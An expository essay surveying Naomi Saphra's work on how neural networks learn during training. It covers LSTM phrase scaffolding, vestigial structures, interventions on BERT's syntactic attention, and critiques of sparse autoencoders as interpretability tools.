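On the training phrases, the LSTM learned to predict ω sooner if the phrases were familiar, but this can be explained without scaffolding. During training, the correction for a missed ω travels back to α through every symbol in between, where it mixes with the corrections for those symbols. A memorised phrase causes little error of its own and so interferes less. Saphra and Lopez confirmed that gradients were smaller across familiar phrases, and accepted that faster learning alone couldn't show whether scaffolding was responsible.

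The LSTM trained on familiar phrases never predicted ω when the symbols in the middle were random. But when Saphra and Lopez used contextual decomposition to isolate the contribution of α, they found that this contribution did predict ω at the right moment, even among random symbols, and began to do so earlier in training than in the unfamiliar version. The LSTM had learned the rule, although it looked as though it had only memorised whole sequences.

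The failure came from the way the LSTM combined α with the phrase. For phrases of eight symbols, Saphra and Lopez added the phrase's contribution one symbol at a time. In the unfamiliar version, α alone was enough to give ω a high probability. In the familiar version, the probability rose substantially with each symbol until the phrase was complete. DI between α and the phrase was also much higher in the familiar version, and it increased during training.

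The frequencies make this good evidence for the bottom-up hypothesis. A familiar phrase comes before ω ten times and occurs elsewhere 1,000 times, so on its own it predicts ω about 1% of the time. An unfamiliar phrase comes before ω every time. A learner guided by those frequencies would rely on the phrase more when it was unfamiliar, but the LSTM did the opposite. It seems to have used the familiar phrases because it could already represent them well. The end of a known phrase may simply mark where ω is due, so that the LSTM doesn't have to count symbols. It would still be building on the phrase, but that is quite different from learning grammar.

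### When familiar phrases get in the way

So the familiar phrases helped the LSTM learn the rule early but stopped it from applying the rule to new material. In an earlier version of the paper, *Word Interdependence Exposes How LSTMs Compose Representations*, Saphra and Lopez (2020) reported that even on the phrases from training, the LSTM trained on familiar phrases reached a lower peak performance than the other LSTM and tended to get worse if training went on too long.

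Saphra and Lopez connect this with curriculum learning. Dakun Zhang and colleagues found in 2017 that a translation system did better after one epoch if it started with short sentences, but Xuan Zhang and colleagues found in 2018 that such systems ended up worse than those trained in random order. If a model builds its long patterns on whatever short ones it knows, starting with short sentences could make it depend too heavily on those short patterns. This is also consistent with Saphra's recollection that starting her undergraduate networks on easy text was "poison" later. In both papers, she and Lopez suggest that length, including the depth of the grammatical tree, may be a poor basis for a curriculum.

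The LSTM can learn an artificial phrase like "424 363 677" only by memorising it, whereas a reader recognises "Socrates is mortal" as a clause without having seen those exact words before. A model that has learned what clauses look like might apply "either/or" to new clauses quite well. Saphra and Lopez say they can't be confident that natural phrases behave the same way. They also didn't show that scaffolding causes the order of learning in the SVCCA study. Saphra writes that "we don't present any causal evidence", and that a causal test would have to disrupt the scaffolding and check whether the order changed.

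### Transformers

The finding may not carry over to Transformers, because an LSTM has to carry α through every symbol of the phrase to reach ω, while a Transformer's attention can link the two directly. In the thesis, Saphra addresses whether the results generalise: "Perhaps not, but the methods can."

She has since helped apply a similar measure to Transformers. In *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025) found that words closer together in the syntax tree interact more in GPT-2, which predicts the next word as Saphra's LSTMs do. They held constant the distance between the two words in the sentence and their distance from the word the model was predicting. They call the correlation strong, but the significant values lie between −0.05 and −0.09, which is very weak. In BERT, which predicts missing words, some correlations were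 positive and others negative. The result was clearer for idioms such as "break a leg", whose words interacted more than other pairs in both models.

The contrast between the models calls for caution, because an earlier version of the paper reported the opposite. In *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) reported stronger correlations in BERT and concluded that BERT relied more on syntax than GPT-2 did. Both versions examined fully trained models, so neither tests how a Transformer learns.

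Work on artificial grammars comes closer to that, but its findings are mixed. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, describe a strictly bottom-up procedure. It finds neighbouring symbols that correlate with the right answer, groups them into units, and then does the same with the units. Transformers and convolutional networks needed the amount of data that the theory of this procedure predicts. This is only indirect evidence that they follow the procedure, since another way of learning might require the same amount. The networks also had to name the category at the top of each sentence's tree, not predict the next word.

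Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025), in *Unraveling Syntax*, did train small Transformers to predict the next symbol, but the models didn't master the simple parts of a grammar first. Their errors fell together on all the subgrammars, which are self-contained parts of a grammar, like the rules for noun phrases in English. Schulz and colleagues contrast this with Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), who found that Transformers learned in distinct stages, using more distant context as they got more data. Cagnetta and Wyart used grammars without recursion, and their models predicted only the last symbol of each sequence.

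Parallel learning counts against the idea that a model must finish learning short patterns before it starts on long ones. It is less of a problem for Saphra and Lopez's narrower claim that the long patterns depend on the short ones, because both could improve at the same time. Schulz and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to the scaffold experiment, in which they trained models on one subgrammar before the full grammar. Two-layer Transformers could reach a lower final loss this way, despite spending less time on the full grammar, but four-layer ones did not. The early training also had a lasting effect on the models' representations. Learning the subgrammar first helped at least the smallest models, perhaps because they could reuse its rules, whereas Saphra and Lopez's familiar phrases were random. Schulz and colleagues left LSTMs for future work.

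## Why Saphra says a finished model cannot explain itself

Saphra writes at the end of her thesis that a network may finish training with behavior that looks human without having learned it as a human would, so an LSTM "should be understood as an artificial neural network". She offers her three studies as examples of what this approach can reveal.

She also acknowledges that she had not studied Transformers, or how the loss varies across the space of possible weights. She didn't know whether sudden changes during training affect everything a model is learning at once, or each concept at its own time. She also couldn't promise better models, because it was unclear whether strengthening a network's natural tendencies would help or harm it. She argues that understanding why systems work is basic science and worth doing anyway.

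Saphra makes a sharper complaint in an earlier chapter, under the heading "The Perils of Creationism". She thinks researchers who look only at a finished network are liable to make the same kind of mistake Europeans made about cuckoos. For centuries, Europeans thought a bird raising a cuckoo chick was honoured to have a guest. Only the evolutionary history of such birds makes it clear that the cuckoo is tricking its host.

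She reused this passage to open *Interpretability Creationism* in 2023, and her claims have grown stronger over time. In the thesis, she wrote that syntactic patterns "may well be vestigial". The essay proposes studying training to supplement other interpretability research. In 2025 she told Quanta Magazine that "nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent", adapting a famous line about biology and evolution. The description of her 2026 episode of The Information Bottleneck goes further, attributing to her the view that many structures in trained models are vestigial and that nobody can do interpretability without understanding training.

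### The argument of the essay

The reasoning in Saphra's essay comes down to this:

1. A structure that a researcher finds in a trained model may be one that the model needs. It may instead be vestigial, like the human tailbone: it helped early in training and no longer does. Or it may be a side effect that never helped at all, which is how Saphra describes junk DNA.
2. These can look alike in the final weights, and people readily invent a purpose for whatever they find.
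3. Switching the structure off doesn't always settle the matter. The rest of the network has never had to work without it, and may fail for that reason alone.
4. The history of the structure can help to tell the cases apart.

Her conclusion is practical. Anyone who analyses a trained model should repeat the analysis on several earlier checkpoints.

Saphra illustrates this with a mistake she nearly made. Her co-authors had trained text classifiers repeatedly with different seeds and found that the results fell into distinct clusters that generalised differently. They suspected that each run was getting trapped in one region of the loss landscape. But one cluster might just have contained slower runs that would eventually have joined the other. The final weights alone could not have ruled this out. The checkpoints showed that models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached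 to it as training went on, so the trapping was real, although some other models did move to the better cluster.

The essay claims less than its title suggests. Saphra accepts that some claims can be made without studying a model's history, such as the claim that a neuron responds to a certain property. Even ancient people, she says, knew that eyes see, hearts pump blood "and brains are refrigerators". The last example is a joke, but it also shows that a purpose can seem obvious and be wrong.

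### From the child to the species

The thesis takes its main comparison from developmental linguistics, though it declines to liken models to children. In some ways that comparison is still the better fit, because a training run follows the same model as it changes, and checkpoints are like repeated visits to it. Chiang and colleagues described their 2020 study of ALBERT, a relative of BERT, as "embryology".

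A child develops under the influence of genes with a long history, whereas a network's weights start out random. Evolution is a closer match for training than child development is, because in both, structure builds up from nothing through small, unplanned changes, each a response to the conditions of the moment. That is how an animal comes to have a tailbone. But evolution involves a population of individuals that reproduce and compete, while SGD calculates how to adjust the weights of a single network.

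The comparison can suggest what to look for, but only experiments on networks can show whether vestigial structures exist in them and how common they are.

### Selective neurons in image classifiers

The example that Saphra gave Quanta Magazine comes from vision. Some neurons in image classifiers respond strongly to one class of picture, such as cats, and it is natural to assume that the network relies on them to recognise cats. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, scored each neuron's selectivity as

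$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ its average for all the others. (They also add a tiny constant to the denominator, to avoid dividing by zero.) A neuron that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8.

The usual test of a neuron's importance is ablation, which means switching the neuron off in the finished network. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that selective neurons were no more important than others by this test. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, more selective neurons even tended to matter less (a correlation of −0.43).

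Leavitt and Morcos objected that ablation can't show whether a network had to learn selective neurons in the first place. Several neurons may also do the same job, so that losing one makes little difference. They therefore intervened in training, by adding a term to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha \cdot \overline{SI}$$

where $\overline{SI}$ is the average selectivity across the network. A negative $\alpha$ makes selectivity costly, so training discourages it, while a positive $\alpha$ encourages it. They trained 20 networks with different seeds at each setting.

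Discouraging selectivity raised accuracy by over 2% on Tiny ImageNet, another image collection. On CIFAR-10, the researchers could cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy, while cutting it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by roughly 2%. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy in every case. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that performance "actually improves" if one prevents selective neurons from developing. That is true of the Tiny ImageNet result but too general for the whole study. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports a related experiment that supports her, in which networks with less selectivity also performed better on naturally corrupted images.

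None of this shows that selective neurons are vestigial, because they might never have been useful. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive et al., 2023) tracked selectivity during training. In the early and intermediate layers, it rose sharply in the first few epochs, fell quickly over the next few and then settled at a level specific to each layer. Ablating selective neurons did much more damage during the early peak than later. This is Saphra's clearest case, because it matches what one would expect of a vestige.

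Discouraging selectivity from the start of training helped on Tiny ImageNet, which is hard to explain if early selectivity helps a network to train. Perhaps networks can reach the same accuracy in more than one way, and selective neurons are just the default.

### Suppressing syntax while BERT trains

The most direct test in language models is *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), which Saphra wrote with Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and others. An attention head is a component of a Transformer that decides how much weight to give each of the other words when processing one word. In BERT, some heads specialise in grammatical relations, so one might link nouns to their adjectives and another might link verbs to their objects. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure, and they asked whether BERT needs it to handle grammar.

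They trained BERT from three random seeds and saved checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they derived a rough grammatical tree from the attention weights and checked how many words it attached to the right parent. They also tested the model on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. The model passes a pair if it scores the grammatical sentence higher, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

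The loss fell steeply between roughly 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. The attention structure appeared abruptly as the fall began, then levelled off. BLiMP scores started to climb soon afterwards. Chen and colleagues call such sudden improvements breakthroughs.

To test whether the structure was responsible for the ability, they added a term to the loss that penalised attention between grammatically linked words. Reversing the term's sign rewarded that attention instead. After 100,000 steps, the averages were as follows (GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, and the models had some further training on each task before being tested on it):

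| Treatment of the attention structure | Loss (lower is better) | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

When the structure was suppressed, the sudden rise in grammatical ability did not occur. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for complex grammar. "Necessary" is a strong word for a fall from 0.74 to 0.67, and they acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of what it has lost. The penalty also discourages BERT from attending to the words that are most informative about grammar, so some of the damage could come from losing that information rather than from losing specialised heads.

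Suppressing the structure briefly had more surprising results. When BERT couldn't use grammatical neighbours, it began to improve by some other strategy at around 6,000 steps. If the researchers lifted the penalty well before that, the structure formed sooner and more strongly than usual, and the loss ended slightly lower, though this advantage faded in longer runs. If they waited too long, the sharp rise in structure never happened. Lifting the penalty midway through the switch to the other strategy produced the worst models. This looks like a critical period, although Saphra had written in her thesis that nobody had found a particular one in language models.

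The intervention suggested that the structure mattered and was not a vestige. Saphra's co-authors had reason to suspect it was one, because when they compared models trained from different seeds, those with more of the structure were no better at grammar. Studying training can provide evidence that a structure matters, as well as evidence that it is a vestige.

### Comparing hundreds of runs

Saphra also told Quanta Magazine about a recent paper that used random differences between training runs to connect internal structure with behaviour. The paper isn't named in the interview, but the description fits *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), which she co-wrote.

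They trained 270 small Transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false. In the training data, every true string was properly nested, like (()), and every false one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could therefore score perfectly by checking the nesting or just by counting. They then tested the networks on strings like )(, which have equal numbers of each bracket but are not properly nested. They varied the number of layers and heads and the weight decay, a setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, and trained 15 networks with different seeds for every combination.

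All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. On the new strings, they mostly split into counters and nesters. Some networks had heads whose attention marked the places where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones, which the researchers could see without using any of the new strings. These networks were usually nesters. A parallel experiment with 79 models that turned English statements into questions gave a similar result.

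Then Li and colleagues removed the attention patterns by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly. This weakened the nesting rule in networks with one type of nesting head but strengthened it in networks with another, so the second type of head predicted the behaviour but hindered it. Li and colleagues don't consider these heads vestigial, because weight decay, which earlier research suggests prunes vestigial parts, made them more common. They suspect that the heads are a side effect of learning to nest, or a mechanism that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings.

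They did find a likely vestige of earlier training elsewhere. A few one-layer networks classified the new strings by their first symbol alone, a rule that would have failed on the training data. All of these networks had trained without weight decay, and checkpoints showed that similar networks had gone through a phase of doing the same. The old rule had apparently survived and was still active on unfamiliar strings, though it was suppressed on familiar ones.

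This complicates Saphra's comment to Quanta Magazine that a structure and a behaviour that occur together across many random starts are likely to be "actually linked". They may be linked without the structure producing the behaviour. Conversely, BERT's attention structure didn't track ability across seeds, but suppressing it did harm, perhaps because every normal run had enough of it. Most of the bracket study examines a great many finished models, so it mainly supports repeating training runs. Only the first-symbol rule depends on checkpoints.

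Two further projects extend these methods. The first bears on a question the thesis left open, whether each concept has its own sudden change. According to the summary by Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra found in *Hidden breakthroughs in language model training* that a smooth loss curve can hide breakthroughs in particular skills, which become visible when one splits the loss by type of example. The second project, PolyPythias, is a 2025 release of repeated training runs of the small Pythia language models. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) used nine seeds of the smallest model, with 154 checkpoints each, to trace the attention heads that help it interpret ambiguous words. The layer in which the most important heads formed varied from seed to seed.

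### Objections and replies

Many interpretability researchers would answer that they already test causes by editing a finished model's activations and watching what changes. Saphra replies that a neuron may interact with so much of the network that "messing with it" has unintended effects. Flattening attention in the bracket networks lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but the effects on unfamiliar strings were substantial and only weakly correlated with those on familiar strings (0.24). This gives her some support, since it shows that an ablation result can depend heavily on the test data.

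Still, this reply doesn't remove the need for such experiments. Calling a structure "vestigial" means that it was useful earlier in training but no longer is, and the second part is a claim about the finished model. Ranadive and colleagues needed ablations both early and late in training to make their case. Someone who wants to know what a particular model is using today may not need its history. The history matters for explaining why the structure is there and whether the model had to develop it.

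Saphra concedes that SGD, which has no population or natural selection, "is not literally biological evolution". But her argument requires only a reason for useless structures to persist, and in networks they can persist because nothing in the gradient removes a structure that has stopped affecting the loss. Weight decay does wear such structures down, which would explain why the first-symbol rule survived only in networks trained without it.

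A more serious difficulty is that the order in which things appear is only a correlation. Almost everything in a model improves during training, so something will always come shortly before something else. Saphra accepts this, writing that "Causal claims require interventions!" and that existing claims about training dynamics may need experiments to confirm them. Suppressing BERT's attention structure therefore provides stronger evidence than the order of its two breakthroughs.

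Saphra has no complete answer to the shortage of material. The essay's claim of "very little overhead" holds for anyone who uses models with public checkpoints, such as MultiBERTs or Pythia. But an experiment like the one on BERT requires training the model again under new conditions, which outsiders cannot do with the largest commercial models. According to aadimnepal's notes on The Information Bottleneck, Saphra herself pointed out that nobody trains a frontier model fifty times, so a behaviour that appears in one may be an accident of its seed. Li and colleagues expect random variation to matter less in larger models, though not to disappear. It is therefore unknown how common vestigial structures are in the largest models, and the "many" in the podcast's description goes beyond the published cases.

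### Sparse autoencoders

On the podcast, Saphra used this argument to criticize sparse autoencoders (SAEs), one of the most popular tools in interpretability. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each item, or feature, corresponds to a concept the model uses. The Information Bottleneck's description summarizes her view as "SAEs are basically topic models". Topic models, an older technique, sort text into themes by finding words that occur together.

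The notes by aadimnepal explain the worry. Text is full of interpretable structure, so a method that groups activations may recover that structure and reveal little about what the model does with it. A simple check is to apply the same method to an untrained network, which is in effect the first checkpoint. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* applied this check to Pythia models of many sizes. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as high on interpretability as features from trained ones.

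*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. Versions with partly random features scored about as well as fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. Both results support Saphra's suspicion by showing that the usual scores are poor evidence of a mechanism, but they don't show that every feature is an artefact.

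Defenders reasonably propose a different use for sparse autoencoders. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) grants that the method may be weak at acting on concepts already identified, but argues that it is powerful for finding ones researchers hadn't thought of. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* fully accepts the comparison to topic models. It derives the autoencoder's objective from a topic model, concludes that features are themes rather than a means of steering a model, and uses them to sort text by topic.

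This fully answers Saphra's objection when the tool is used to explore a collection of documents, since it hardly matters there whether a theme comes from the text or from the network. But the 2025 defence also recommends the tool for auditing models and for safety work, where the distinction matters a great deal. An auditor would still need evidence that the model uses the concept.

### From explaining models to designing them

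The paper by Biderman and colleagues, which Saphra also co-wrote, extends her case from interpretability to AI research in general. It criticizes the habit of training a model first and correcting its faults afterwards. One of its examples is the image generator DALL-E 2, which produced mostly white men for prompts like "CEO". OpenAI responded by adding words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts without telling them, which changed the pictures but left the model's bias in place.

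Biderman and colleagues propose judging a science of training by whether it lets researchers predict a model's properties before training ends, then intervene when a run is going wrong, and eventually design training that produces the properties they want. Prediction already works well for the loss, because scaling laws estimate it from a model's size and computing budget, but it is much less advanced for abilities, biases and safety. They add that success at these tasks wouldn't be enough, since researchers can fit a curve to past runs without knowing what drives it.

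They expect some to reply that companies can't wait for a theory while people are already using the models. They agree that quick fixes are often necessary, but say that the study of training should supplement them. They tell those who would leave the research to AI systems that faster progress towards better models is not the same as understanding them. That distinction matters less to someone who only wants a model that works, and for such a reader the paper's case depends on whether its predictions come true.

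They see some of the most progress on memorisation. Researchers working with Pythia predicted that a model would be more likely to memorise text that appeared late in training. Their first experiments showed no such effect, but later ones with better methods did. Partly trained checkpoints were also better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting what a model would finally memorise. But without training a large model, nobody can yet reliably predict which passages it will memorise.
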